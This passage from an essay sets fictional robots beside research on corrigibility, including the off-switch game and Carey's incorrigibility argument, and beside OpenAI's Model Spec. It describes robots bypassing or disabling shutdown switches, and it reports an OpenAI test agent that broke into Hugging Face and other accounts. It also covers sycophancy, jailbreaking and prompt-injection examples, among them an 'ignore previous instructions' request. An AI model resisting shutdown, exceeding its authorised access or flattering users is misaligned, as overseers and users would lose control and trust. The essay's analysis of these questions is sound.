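Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that this would be risky. An AI that can change its values is less useful than one with fixed values and may be more dangerous, and they say it might be wise never to build one. Their position is close to Bryson's, though she mainly wants to protect people and they also want to protect the AI. Schwitzgebel does not object to a safe and aligned machine as long as its makers know that it lacks human-like moral standing.

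He allows one exception. He thinks it might be reasonable to build a safe, aligned AI person if humanity were in danger and only such a person could save it. But a frightened inventor is a poor judge of whether this is the case, and Sledge would have been sure that it was.

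## When is it better to obey than to learn?

Sledge saw only two options for his humanoids. They could obey anyone, including generals, or they could follow a directive that nobody could change. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a third kind of robot, which uses a person's orders to work out what she wants overall and refuses an order that seems to go against that. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual.

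### A robot that weighs its orders

In the model, a person supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round, she orders one of several actions, and the robot carries out that action or a different one. Both aim for the same reward, which measures how good the action is for her.

The reward depends on features of the action. For a cup of tea, these might be its strength and sweetness. The person weights each feature by how much she cares about it, and the reward is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. She knows her weights, but the robot has to estimate them from her orders. She also makes mistakes, though she is less likely to make a serious one than a trivial one.

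Milli and colleagues measure two things:

- Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the person has just ordered.
- The autonomy advantage is the average reward from what the robot does, minus the average reward from what she ordered.

A robot that always does exactly what a person orders has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey to have a positive one.

The main result is that a robot with the right model of the person, acting on its best estimate of her weights, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The first robot can always choose to obey, so it refuses only when it expects another action to be better, and with the right model its expectations are correct on average. The two robots do equally well only if the person never makes a mistake. In that case, her latest order is the best action under every set of weights that fits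 her past orders, so the first robot has no reason to refuse.

As the robot receives more orders, its estimate approaches the true weights. It eventually chooses the best action every time, so it obeys only when the order is right. A person who gives bad orders has more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but the robot learns from her more slowly because each order is weaker evidence.

### Four orders for A and one for B

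Suppose there are only two options, A and B. One is always right and worth 10, and the other is worth 0. The person names the right one 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of one another. At first the robot considers A and B equally likely to be right.

Each order for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each order for B divides them by 4. After four orders for A and one for B, the odds are 64 to 1, so A is right with probability 64/65, or about 0.985.

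| Orders so far | Chance that A is right | Average reward for obeying the latest order | Average reward for refusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| A, A, A, A | 0.996 | 9.96 | 0.04 |
| A, A, A, A, B | 0.985 | 0.15 | 9.85 |

The robot should refuse the fifth order. Over many rounds, a robot that always obeys this person earns 8 per round, while one that learns earns close to 10 as its obedience falls towards 80%. If the person were right only 60% of the time, the learning robot's advantage would approach 4 per round rather than 2, but the same five orders would leave it only 77% sure of A.

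Now suppose that A is coffee with milk and B is black coffee. The person asked for milk on four mornings, but yesterday her doctor told her to give it up, so on the fifth morning she orders black. The robot assumes that the right option never changes, so it makes the same calculation as before, expects 9.85 from adding milk, and refuses her order. It gets 0, whereas obeying would have earned 10.

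The robot doesn't notice its loss either, because in this model it sees her orders but not her rewards. If she keeps ordering black coffee, it will still add milk on the next two mornings. Her fourth order for black brings the odds back to even, and only her fifth makes black the better choice.

A robot does better if its model allows a 5% chance that the right option has switched before each new order. After the first order for black, it is only 77% sure that milk is right, but it still adds the milk. After the second, its confidence falls to 42% and it obeys. It makes the mistake on one morning instead of at least three.

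### When the robot has the wrong model

Milli and colleagues simulated similar failures with ten possible actions and ten features. Some robots lacked features that the person cared about, and others considered features that she didn't care about. The robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Those with unnecessary features obeyed more than a robot with the correct model, but they still reached the full advantage in the end.

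A robot can disobey because its model of what people want is missing a feature. For example, a robot might assume that people like tea either as strong as possible or as weak as possible. Neither preference makes medium tea the best choice, so the robot treats an order for medium tea as a mistake, even if it is the first order it has ever received. A robot that could also represent a dislike of extremes would make the tea.

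How the robot estimates the weights also matters. The best robot in theory combines orders with what it already expects people to want. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that a person wants A, but she orders B. If it believes her orders are right 80% of the time, it is still 69% sure that she wants A, so it refuses her first order. If it believed they were right 95% of the time, it would obey, so its behaviour depends on how well it judges her reliability.

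A simpler method, maximum likelihood, ignores prior expectations and picks the weights that would make the person's orders most probable. In the model, a robot that uses it obeys the first order whenever any plausible weights could justify that order. Misjudging how often the person errs doesn't change the robot's behavior. Milli and colleagues therefore see a reason to prefer this approximation to the theoretically best method, besides its needing less computation.

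A robot can also test whether its model of a person's preferences is missing features. It obeys the first ten orders, but for each one it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first it received. If it would have refused many of them, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this test improved the performance of robots with missing features and did not hurt robots with complete models in the long run.

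The test would catch the problem with medium tea but miss the one with milk. Each coffee order makes sense by itself, and the robot goes wrong only when it adds them together. The doctor's advice might also come after the trial period is over.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err towards obedience. Their simulations support this. An unnecessary feature in the robot's model of what its owner wants only delays the benefit of learning, but a missing one can leave the robot confidently and permanently wrong. A robot that obeys too much also makes mistakes that its owner ordered, and she may notice and correct them, which she can't do if it has stopped taking her orders seriously.

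### Why a robot might accept an off switch

The most important order for a robot to obey is the order to stop. Asimov's Third Law makes his robots protect themselves, but a real robot might resist being switched off even without such a law. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell's explanation that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Almost any goal gives a robot some reason to keep running.

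Their game has one robot, one person and one proposed action, whose value to the person the robot doesn't know. The robot moves first and has three choices:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch.
2. It can propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off.
3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's in which a robot called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, so booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If he asks, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no, and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, on average.

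Rob gains from asking because Alice can stop bad bookings. He wants whatever is good for her, so if she says no, he learns that his plan was bad and drops it. This gives him a reason to accept correction even without a rule telling him to. Sledge left this corrigibility out of his humanoids. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive it from the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants. If Rob knew exactly what the hotel was worth to Alice, he would gain nothing by asking.

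When Rob is confident, however, the incentive to ask is small and easily lost. In Neth's second version, the value lies between −10 and 90, so booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Even a small chance that Alice gives the wrong answer by accident can make asking the worse choice.

| Rob's range for the hotel's value | Book at once | Ask, if Alice always answers correctly | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
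|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | About 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | About 1.2% |

Neth points out that the errors might not be Alice's, since a noisy line could turn her "yes" into a "no". Either way, a confident Rob would stop asking Alice, even though her answers are correct 98 times out of 100.

A machine is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But the same calculation would also justify withholding the switch from an adult passenger whom the car underestimated.

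More uncertainty about what people want would make a robot more willing to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty also makes the robot less useful, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick a sensible action to propose. This loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

Later work has narrowed the result further. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that Alice knows everything relevant to her decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that if each side has information the other lacks, a robot can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. HAL is in roughly that position, because he knows the purpose of the voyage and Bowman does not. Neth adds that a robot might not value learning at all. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst case, and a robot that follows one may avoid asking because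 the answer could mislead it.

### When the fault is in the robot

All these results assume that the robot is uncertain about the right things. The main objection, from Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), is that people most need an off switch when the robot's designers have made a mistake, and the same mistake can remove the robot's reason to obey the switch.

Carey adapts Milli's model. A robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows which value is right, and the two are equally likely. In 10% of robots, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot values the risky plan at either 2 or 54.

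The faulty robot is still uncertain and still learns from orders. But it can learn from them only whether the risky plan is worth 2 or 54, and it prefers that plan to the safe one in both cases, so it chooses the risky plan whatever the person orders. In 5% of cases she loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the gains in the other 95% can make up.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it, because a robot that expects 54 from ignoring the switch won't accept 0 for obeying it. If the designers make the robot obey the switch, the person can order the safe plan and then a shutdown. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9.

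Even a shutdown switch fails if the robot can avoid being where the switch works. Carey considers giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then robots that work properly shut down too. He also considers a reward exactly equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down, so that it has no preference either way. But then a tiny benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts, is enough to make it get rid of the switch.

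The ten-order test doesn't solve the problem either. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. The person always orders the good one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, but then does the bad action forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never switch off, even though it passed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it doesn't cover a robot with the wrong reward function. They listed the effects of such errors as a question for later work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this conditional obedience is a feature, as Milli's team argues, or a bug, as Carey does. Carey has the stronger case on shutdown. When the robot disagrees with the person, it has to use its own model to decide who is wrong, and if the error is in that model, more thought won't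 reveal it. Milli's approach is easier to defend for ordinary orders, where refusing risks only something minor, such as a cup of coffee.

Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the robot is full of mistakes. It resembles the governors that Slocombe and Dennis discuss. A robot might disable it, as Murderbot disabled its governor, so Carey requires that the robot have no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't provide one.

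Others have tried to make robots corrigible without relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single score can make a robot corrigible in every case, and gives the robot separate safety goals that outrank its task. The method resembles Asimov's ranked laws, except that accepting a shutdown comes near the top. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Thornley proposes a robot with no preference between running for a long time and a short time, which would have no reason to try to keep running longer.

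### Helping somebody build a house

The proposals above are mostly small mathematical examples. Computer scientists have begun testing the underlying idea in assistance games, in which a robot must work out a goal it shares with a person. Until recently, these games had fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals.

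The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A player sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to guess it from what the player does. Both can place and break blocks, and they share a score that rises by 1 for each correct change and falls by 1 for each wrong one.

A standard learning method failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. When the researchers scored only the assistant's own blocks, it helped slightly more. They warn that this scoring could be dangerous because it may reward the assistant for stopping the player from building so that it can do the work itself. The machines that took away Aurora's stove similarly stopped her from doing work they could do themselves.

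In AssistanceZero, the researchers' new method, one part of the program predicts the house and the player's next moves, and another uses those predictions to plan. The researchers first tested it with a simulated player, based partly on recordings of five people. This player needed about 245 building actions per house when working alone and about 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%.

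Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They didn't know which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

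The assistant was good at accepting corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it often removed the rest. It treated the correction as evidence about the whole house, just as Rob treats Alice's answer as evidence about the hotel.

The experiment is good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated goal by watching someone, but weaker evidence about obedience, because nobody gave the assistant orders or tried to switch it off. The layout of the house also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment didn't test the problem with the milk.

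### Asking before acting

A robot that is unsure about an order can also ask questions. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reports simulations in which a robot works out a person's goal from her actions and words. Two methods that didn't ask questions made about 13 mistakes per interaction. With questions, the number fell to about 4 for a small language model and 3 for a larger one.

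People can help by making their goals easy to guess. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which the person chooses an action that reveals her goal, and a robot that expects this can infer the goal in a single step. The paper demonstrates this with a simple block-building task. The approach depends on the person cooperating and knowing how the robot will interpret her actions.

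Questions take up people's time, so a robot shouldn't ask about everything. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for an assistant to decide when to ask. The assistant lists several things the user might want, estimates how likely each is, and predicts how the user would answer a question in each case. It asks only if it expects the answer to improve its action enough to justify the user's time.

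In a test of planning household tasks, the method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it often acted immediately and waited for the correction. Ordinary reasoning models did worse, and they asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. The users in these tests were language models playing people, so real users might be less patient or less clear.

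The coffee robot sees less value in asking a question if it assumes that preferences never change, even though this worse model gives it more need to ask. Under that assumption, it expects 9.85 from adding milk, so even a perfectly reliable answer is worth at most 0.15 to it. If it allows a 5% chance of change, it expects about 7.7, and an answer is worth up to 2.3.

### Robots that refuse and explain why

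In *Scientific American*'s *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz describe robots that can refuse an order and explain why. They worry less about rebellious machines than about careless or dishonest people. In one example, a distracted owner tells a household robot to pour the olive oil without realising that the robot is still by the hot stove. In another, a robot leaves the elderly woman it is looking after asleep on a park bench because a passing prankster orders it to buy him a pizza.

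Their robot, a humanoid about two feet tall, goes through a checklist before it obeys:

1. Do I know how to do this?
2. Am I physically able to do it?
3. Am I able to do it right now?
4. Does my role, or my relationship to this person, oblige me to do it?
5. Would it break any rule or ethical principle, or damage me needlessly?

The fourth question would have dealt with the prankster and might have helped Andrew when two strangers ordered him about. The laboratory explains in an article for The Conversation that the robot also has a general rule allowing it to refuse an order if carrying it out could cause harm. The rule doesn't require the robot to refuse, so it can still go ahead when somebody deals with the danger.

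In one demonstration, a person told the robot to walk forward when it was near the edge of a table. The robot answered that it couldn't, because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and the robot agreed. At the next order, it stepped off the table into the person's arms.

Milli's robot would have treated the repeated order as more evidence of what the person wanted. The robot on the table explained its concern, so the person could address it directly. If a coffee robot said "You usually take milk," its owner could mention the doctor, and that one sentence from her would help more than five orders.

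The robot in the demonstration could not tell whether the promise was sincere, and Briggs and Scheutz admit that a malicious person could have tricked it into a bad fall. Their checklist works only if the robot knows enough about the world to apply it. For example, a robot asked to throw a ball out of a window has to know whether there is a street below.

They also tested how people react to a robot's protests. Volunteers had to order the robot to knock down three towers made of cans, including a red one it had just built and claimed to be proud of. For one group it obeyed at once, and everyone had it knock down the red tower. For the other group it objected that it had worked hard on the tower, and by the third order it was kneeling, making sobbing noises and begging them to stop. It would have obeyed a fourth order, but 12 of the 23 people in this group left the tower standing.

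People will listen to a robot that protests, but this robot had no good reason to. It did not warn of any danger and appealed only to their sympathy. Briggs and Scheutz warn that a company could use people's affection for a robot to sell them things. An owner must be able to judge whether a refusal is justified, and she can check the edge of the table much more easily than the robot's feelings.

### Herbie and the humanoids in the model

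Herbie is like a robot in Milli's simulations that is missing a feature. He reads immediate pain very accurately but gives no weight to whether people can rely on what he tells them. The simulations suggest that such a robot will disobey too much. Herbie does so when Calvin orders him to keep quiet about Ashe, and she would not have heard the lie if he had erred towards obedience.

Herbie fits Milli's model less well in other ways. Milli's robot serves one person, while Lanning and Bogert want opposite things from Herbie. Milli's robot would also choose arbitrarily between two equally bad actions, so Calvin's dilemma couldn't have destroyed it. The biggest difference is that Milli's robot wants whatever the person wants. If it learned that Calvin preferred a painful truth to a pleasant lie, it would tell her the truth, but Herbie would still have to count her pain as harm under the First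 Law.

The humanoids resemble the confident robot in *The Off-Switch Game*. They are certain that the Prime Directive is right and consider people bad judges of it, and a robot with both beliefs has the strongest reason to bypass its off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people reason imperfectly, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

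Making the humanoids uncertain about what people want would not be enough, because they follow a directive to guard people. They could learn that Aurora wanted her stove and still take it away. Sledge would first have had to tell them to satisfy people's preferences.

Even then, the robots would need honest answers. Alice's "no" is useful to Rob because she can say it safely and says it only when the hotel is bad for her. Underhill is too afraid of an operation to answer honestly, and a robot that learns nothing from asking has no reason to wait for permission.

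These models mostly leave out the problem raised by the humanoids' brain operations, because they assume the robot can discover a person's preferences but not change them. Neth mentions that the robot might change the person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The humanoids did this to Sledge, who would then have approved anything they proposed.

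## How well do the stories fit the AI systems of today?

Sledge knew what rule his humanoids followed because he wrote the Prime Directive himself and built it into Central's relays. Nobody can wire a rule into a present-day AI system in this way. Developers write down how they want the system to behave, train it towards that behaviour, and then run tests to see how far they have succeeded.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says the document is a target and admits that its models don't always meet it.

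### Obedience that has to be learned

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns from a huge amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. This training doesn't make the program obedient, so its makers train it further on conversations and on people's preferences. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a second program learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes more answers, and training strengthens whatever behaviour the second program scores highly.

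In a variant called Constitutional AI, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, and the results replace many of the human comparisons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, takes this approach.

Of the machines in these stories, Chiang's digients are the most like today's AI systems, because their owners also have to teach them by praise. The risk is much the same, since praise can teach the wrong lesson, as it did with Natasha.

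OpenAI gives several reasons why its models stray from the Model Spec. Training can't cover every situation, and it may lag behind a new version of the text or teach something the company didn't intend. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that always asks before deleting a file in training may have learned to be careful with things people can't get back, or only to ask when it sees the word "delete". In the second case, it may delete files without asking when somebody tells it to "tidy up".

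Herbie can misjudge what harms people, but nobody can talk him into ignoring harm. Users can sometimes talk a language model out of its rules (known as jailbreaking), and researchers have done the same to commercial robots. A present-day model is not strictly compelled to follow its rules, because a good enough argument may get it to act against its training.

OpenAI tries to close this gap with another instruction. Its *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model not to let a user's arguments affect how it reads the higher rules, whether the user claims that thousands of people will die or offers a clever reading under which the rules permit his request. Such an instruction might have helped the sixty-two Nestors who sat and watched the weight fall. But the model learns to follow OpenAI's instruction through training, so this instruction can fail too.

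One clear advantage of trained obedience over the kind Sledge built into his robots is that developers can change it. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec repeatedly since 2024, partly because of public complaints, and it can retrain its models to match.

### Whose orders count?

Under Asimov's Second Law, a robot has to obey any human being, which is how two strangers came close to destroying Andrew. OpenAI ranks people by their role. The 2025 version of the Model Spec sets out a "chain of command" with five levels of authority:

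1. Root rules, which OpenAI writes and nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System rules, which OpenAI can vary from one product to another.
3. Instructions from developers, the customers who build applications on the model.
4. Instructions from users, the people who use those applications.
5. Guidelines, which give way to a mere hint. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has in effect given it permission to swear.

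OpenAI replaced this version on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds the hierarchy essentially unchanged.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor and tells it to give pupils hints but not solutions. A pupil tells it to ignore its previous instructions and solve the problem. The tutor offers to work through the problem with him and asks for the first equation.

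The chain of command ranks messages by role, which avoids the mistake of the Georges, who looked for whoever was fittest to give orders and chose each other. A model's own messages carry no authority, however clever the model is, and neither does text it finds on a web page. If a user pastes in an article that ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and send them to a stranger, the model should point out the request and send nothing.

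The drawback is that a sensible user ranks below a foolish developer. OpenAI expects competition to help, since developers who restrict their users too much should lose customers, although competition did not save Two Rivers. The model also has to identify where an instruction comes from, so Clarke's point about judgement applies here as much as to Asimov's robots. If the model mistakes a stranger's text for its user's wish, it will give that text the user's rank in the chain of command and obey the stranger.

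The Model Spec looks like Asimov's laws because both rank their rules, but the two differ on several points that matter in the stories.

| Question | Asimov's robots | OpenAI's Model Spec (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose orders count? | Any human being's | OpenAI's, then developers', then users' |
| Must the machine prevent harm as well as avoid causing it? | Yes | The highest rules are mostly prohibitions |
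| What if two of the highest rules conflict? | The robot may break down | It should do nothing |
| Should the machine protect itself? | Yes, unless a higher law forbids it | Not as a goal of its own |
| May it act for humanity on its own initiative? | Two robots in a late novel decide that they must | No |

The highest rules for OpenAI's models are mostly prohibitions, so the models are in roughly the same position as Nestor 10, whose makers left out his duty to rescue people. Leaving out that duty would also have spared Herbie his breakdown.

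Calvin objects to the shortened law because a Nestor could drop a weight and then decide not to catch it. OpenAI's guidance on side effects covers something like this case. Under that guidance, before a model does anything irreversible, it should prepare for the possibility that its plan will fail or somebody will shut it down halfway. A robot that relied on catching the weight would not meet that standard. However, this guidance ranks lower in the October 2026 version, and a user can explicitly override it.

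The last row concerns the robots in *Robots and Empire*, who placed a law about humanity above the First Law. OpenAI forbids its models from doing the equivalent. The company aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that aim independently, because they would then be deciding whether people's instructions were good for society.

### Warn, then obey

OpenAI wants its models to refuse to help with tasks like building weapons or abusing children. Outside those limits, it mostly wants them to do what the user asks without lecturing. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it and mention the heavy regulation, without demanding that the user justify the request.

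In the text of October 2026, OpenAI describes two ways for a model to go wrong. It can follow instructions too literally and fail when its users haven't foreseen a problem. Or it can privately decide what somebody "really" wants and act on that, which OpenAI calls paternalism. To avoid both, the model should point out what the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to him. If he is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest that he may regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision he has already made.

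Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report on the update, describes one of the new examples, in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask him once whether he wants to make an exception, and order the cake if he says yes. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask. By contrast, Williamson's humanoids took away Aurora's sweets when she hadn't asked them to, and didn't give them back when she cried.

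The robot that Milli and colleagues modelled would refuse an order once it was confident enough that another action was better. OpenAI's model is supposed to do little more than ask, even when it is just as confident. OpenAI has therefore chosen more obedience than that analysis would justify for a robot that knows its owner well.

OpenAI's rules are strictest when the model acts on a user's behalf. The model and the user must first agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example of booking a business trip to London, the model proposes a limit of $4,000 and twenty-four hours. The model must then stay within the agreed scope, even if exceeding it would clearly benefit the user.

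OpenAI's rule would have stopped Murderbot from rescuing Sekai, the miner who fell down the shaft, because the rescue was outside its scope. OpenAI wrote the rule with travel bookings and computer code in mind. It seems sensible for those tasks, where an unwelcome surprise is more likely than an emergency. A robot in a mine would need an exception for emergencies, and somebody would have to define what counts as one.

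### Rules or character?

Anthropic has gone further towards trusting a model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October update has, if anything, widened the gap.

The two companies might often want the same answer from a model, but they would explain its failures differently. If a model sends an email without checking with its user when it should have, OpenAI can point to the rule it broke, while a company that relies on character has to ask what in the model's character led it to send the email.

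OpenAI argues that even a very capable model needs more than an instruction to be helpful and safe. The company says intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where everybody agrees what a correct answer is, but people disagree about what is helpful or safe. If that instruction were the only rule, the public would have nothing definite to challenge, and the model would decide every disputed case.

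The October text still leaves models somewhat more room for judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes this to models now taking more consequential actions and meeting situations that their instructions don't address. The company has reorganised the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling the first of these "the foundation of this approach". Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

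### Herbie with a memory

Herbie tells people what they want to hear, as sycophantic chatbots do, but for a different reason. He lies because the truth would hurt someone, which the First Law forbids. A language model can learn to do the same without any idea of pain. If the people who compare its answers prefer the ones that agree with them, training will reward agreement. In this respect a chatbot is more like Annie, who learned what to say from the changes in Doug's face.

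OpenAI has several rules against sycophancy. In its 2025 text, the company compares the model to a conscientious employee, who shouldn't say yes to everything and may politely object, but respects the final decision. The company also recognises that its rule about warmth can conflict with its rule against lying, so it allows ordinary politeness but forbids white lies.

Another rule is directly relevant to "Liar!" Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users may explicitly ask the model to take a particular point of view, but that it shouldn't infer such a wish from what it thinks they want to hear. Calvin never asked Herbie for a comforting story, but he saw in her mind that she longed for one and treated the longing as a request.

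Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, which gives them a little of the advantage Herbie had from reading minds. Clubic describes a user who has told ChatGPT that he is a committed Democrat and then asks about a US Supreme Court decision. The model could easily guess which answer would please him, but OpenAI wants it to give the arguments on both sides unless he has asked for a partisan view.

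OpenAI does leave some room for tact. In the 2025 version, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The preferred answer is that some people believe in her and some don't, with a few words about the fun of finding a surprise in the morning. A flat "no" counts as a mistake, because the user may be a parent with a child listening. Herbie's reasoning was similar, but he lied to protect a hope that was bound to collapse as soon as Ashe mentioned his wedding, while the tooth fairy answer contains nothing false and protects a harmless game that the parent probably started.

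Calvin, Lanning and Bogert found Herbie out because they worked in the same building and what he had told them didn't match. ChatGPT's users are mostly strangers to one another. It could tell two people on opposite sides of a quarrel that each was right, and neither would ever know. A chatbot's flattery might therefore last much longer than Herbie's did, and researchers who want to detect it have to deliberately ask the same question from both sides, as Lanning and Bogert did by accident.

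### An agent that went too far

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent built on its technology when the agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent here means a model that can act on computers by itself.

According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that the agent had also accessed four accounts on four services. The company had found nothing else as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face, which it called a "platform-level compromise".

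CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* treats the hack as a case of models breaking rules while pursuing goals people had given them. On this reading, the models resemble Nestor 10, who took an order to get lost so seriously that he attacked the woman who found him. Like him, they pursued a task in a way that the person who set it would never have approved.

The comparison is weaker on two points. Nestor 10's makers had removed the part of his law that would have made him reveal himself, whereas OpenAI had already published rules that should have kept its agent at home. The 2025 text prohibits hacking without explicit authorisation. It also tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even if it seems to be in a test. (Those rules apply to the models in OpenAI's products, and a model under evaluation may not have had all of the same training.)

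The motive is also harder to classify. The agent may have carried out its task too zealously, as Nestor 10 did, or it may have been trying to get a good test result by any available means. In the second case, Annie would be a better match than Asimov's robots, because she also worked for a score.

Unlike Sledge, who was blocked by a guard of humanoids, OpenAI kept the power to deactivate its model. It told the public that the model had been "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted".

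### Does any of them want to learn?

The robots in these stories want to learn about people but are also compelled to obey. People disagree about whether any present-day AI system has such a wish to learn, and the evidence is poor.

When a chatbot says it is curious, that may be because it learned to write from people, who often say so, or because its makers told it to sound that way. Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec had a section headed "be curious". It ranked at the level of a user's own instructions, so a user could switch the curiosity off by asking. OpenAI removed the section in October 2026 and described the change as retiring guidance on style. Mowshowitz regrets the removal, particularly because a section on loving humanity went at the same time, and he doesn't think either section was about style.

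Herbie's interest in people looks different because no one had asked for it. A language model would show something comparable if it persistently tried to learn something when doing so served no task and hadn't been rewarded in training. Trying to find out how a test is scored wouldn't count, because that knowledge could help the model get a better score.

OpenAI's 2025 text allows a model to pursue only the goals that its instructions imply. It forbids goals such as self-preservation and gathering resources, and a wish to understand people for its own sake would break the same rule. If OpenAI succeeds, its models will show no sign of such a wish and so will fail the second part of the test for this group of robots.

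### Asking a model about 824 stories

If a present-day system took HAL's place, would it open the pod bay doors? Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), three of the researchers on the robot constitutions, put questions of this kind to Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro in *SciFi-Benchmark*. Newer models have long since replaced it, but the method is still of interest:

1. A language model listed works in which a robot or an AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. The list ran to 824 films, series, novels and other books, including 95 scientific ones.
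2. For each work, it recalled the moments of decision and described each from the machine's point of view, leaving out names and ending with "What do I do?"
3. It recorded what the machine did and invented other things, good and bad, that it could have done.
4. It wrote rules that would have prevented the bad choices and allowed the good ones.

This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers. People labelled only 51 of the questions, which had 264 usable answers. These came from six works: *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *2001*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and *Superintelligence*, a non-fiction book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Three people marked each answer as desirable, undesirable or neutral. For the main results, the researchers used the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

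In the question about HAL, one crew member is dead and the other wants to come back aboard. All three people approved of opening the airlock and telling him the truth about the mission. They rejected the other options, including one in which HAL pretends the door is broken while secretly arranging a rescue from Earth. Gemini, given a set of written rules to apply, made the same four judgements.

The researchers also ran the test in an "adversary mode", in which they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad. They call a written set of rules a constitution.

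| Whose choices or judgements? | Agreement with people | Agreement in adversary mode |
|---|---|---|
| The machines in the works | 21.2% | Not applicable |
| Gemini without written rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws, amended once by Gemini | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with 128 rules drawn from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

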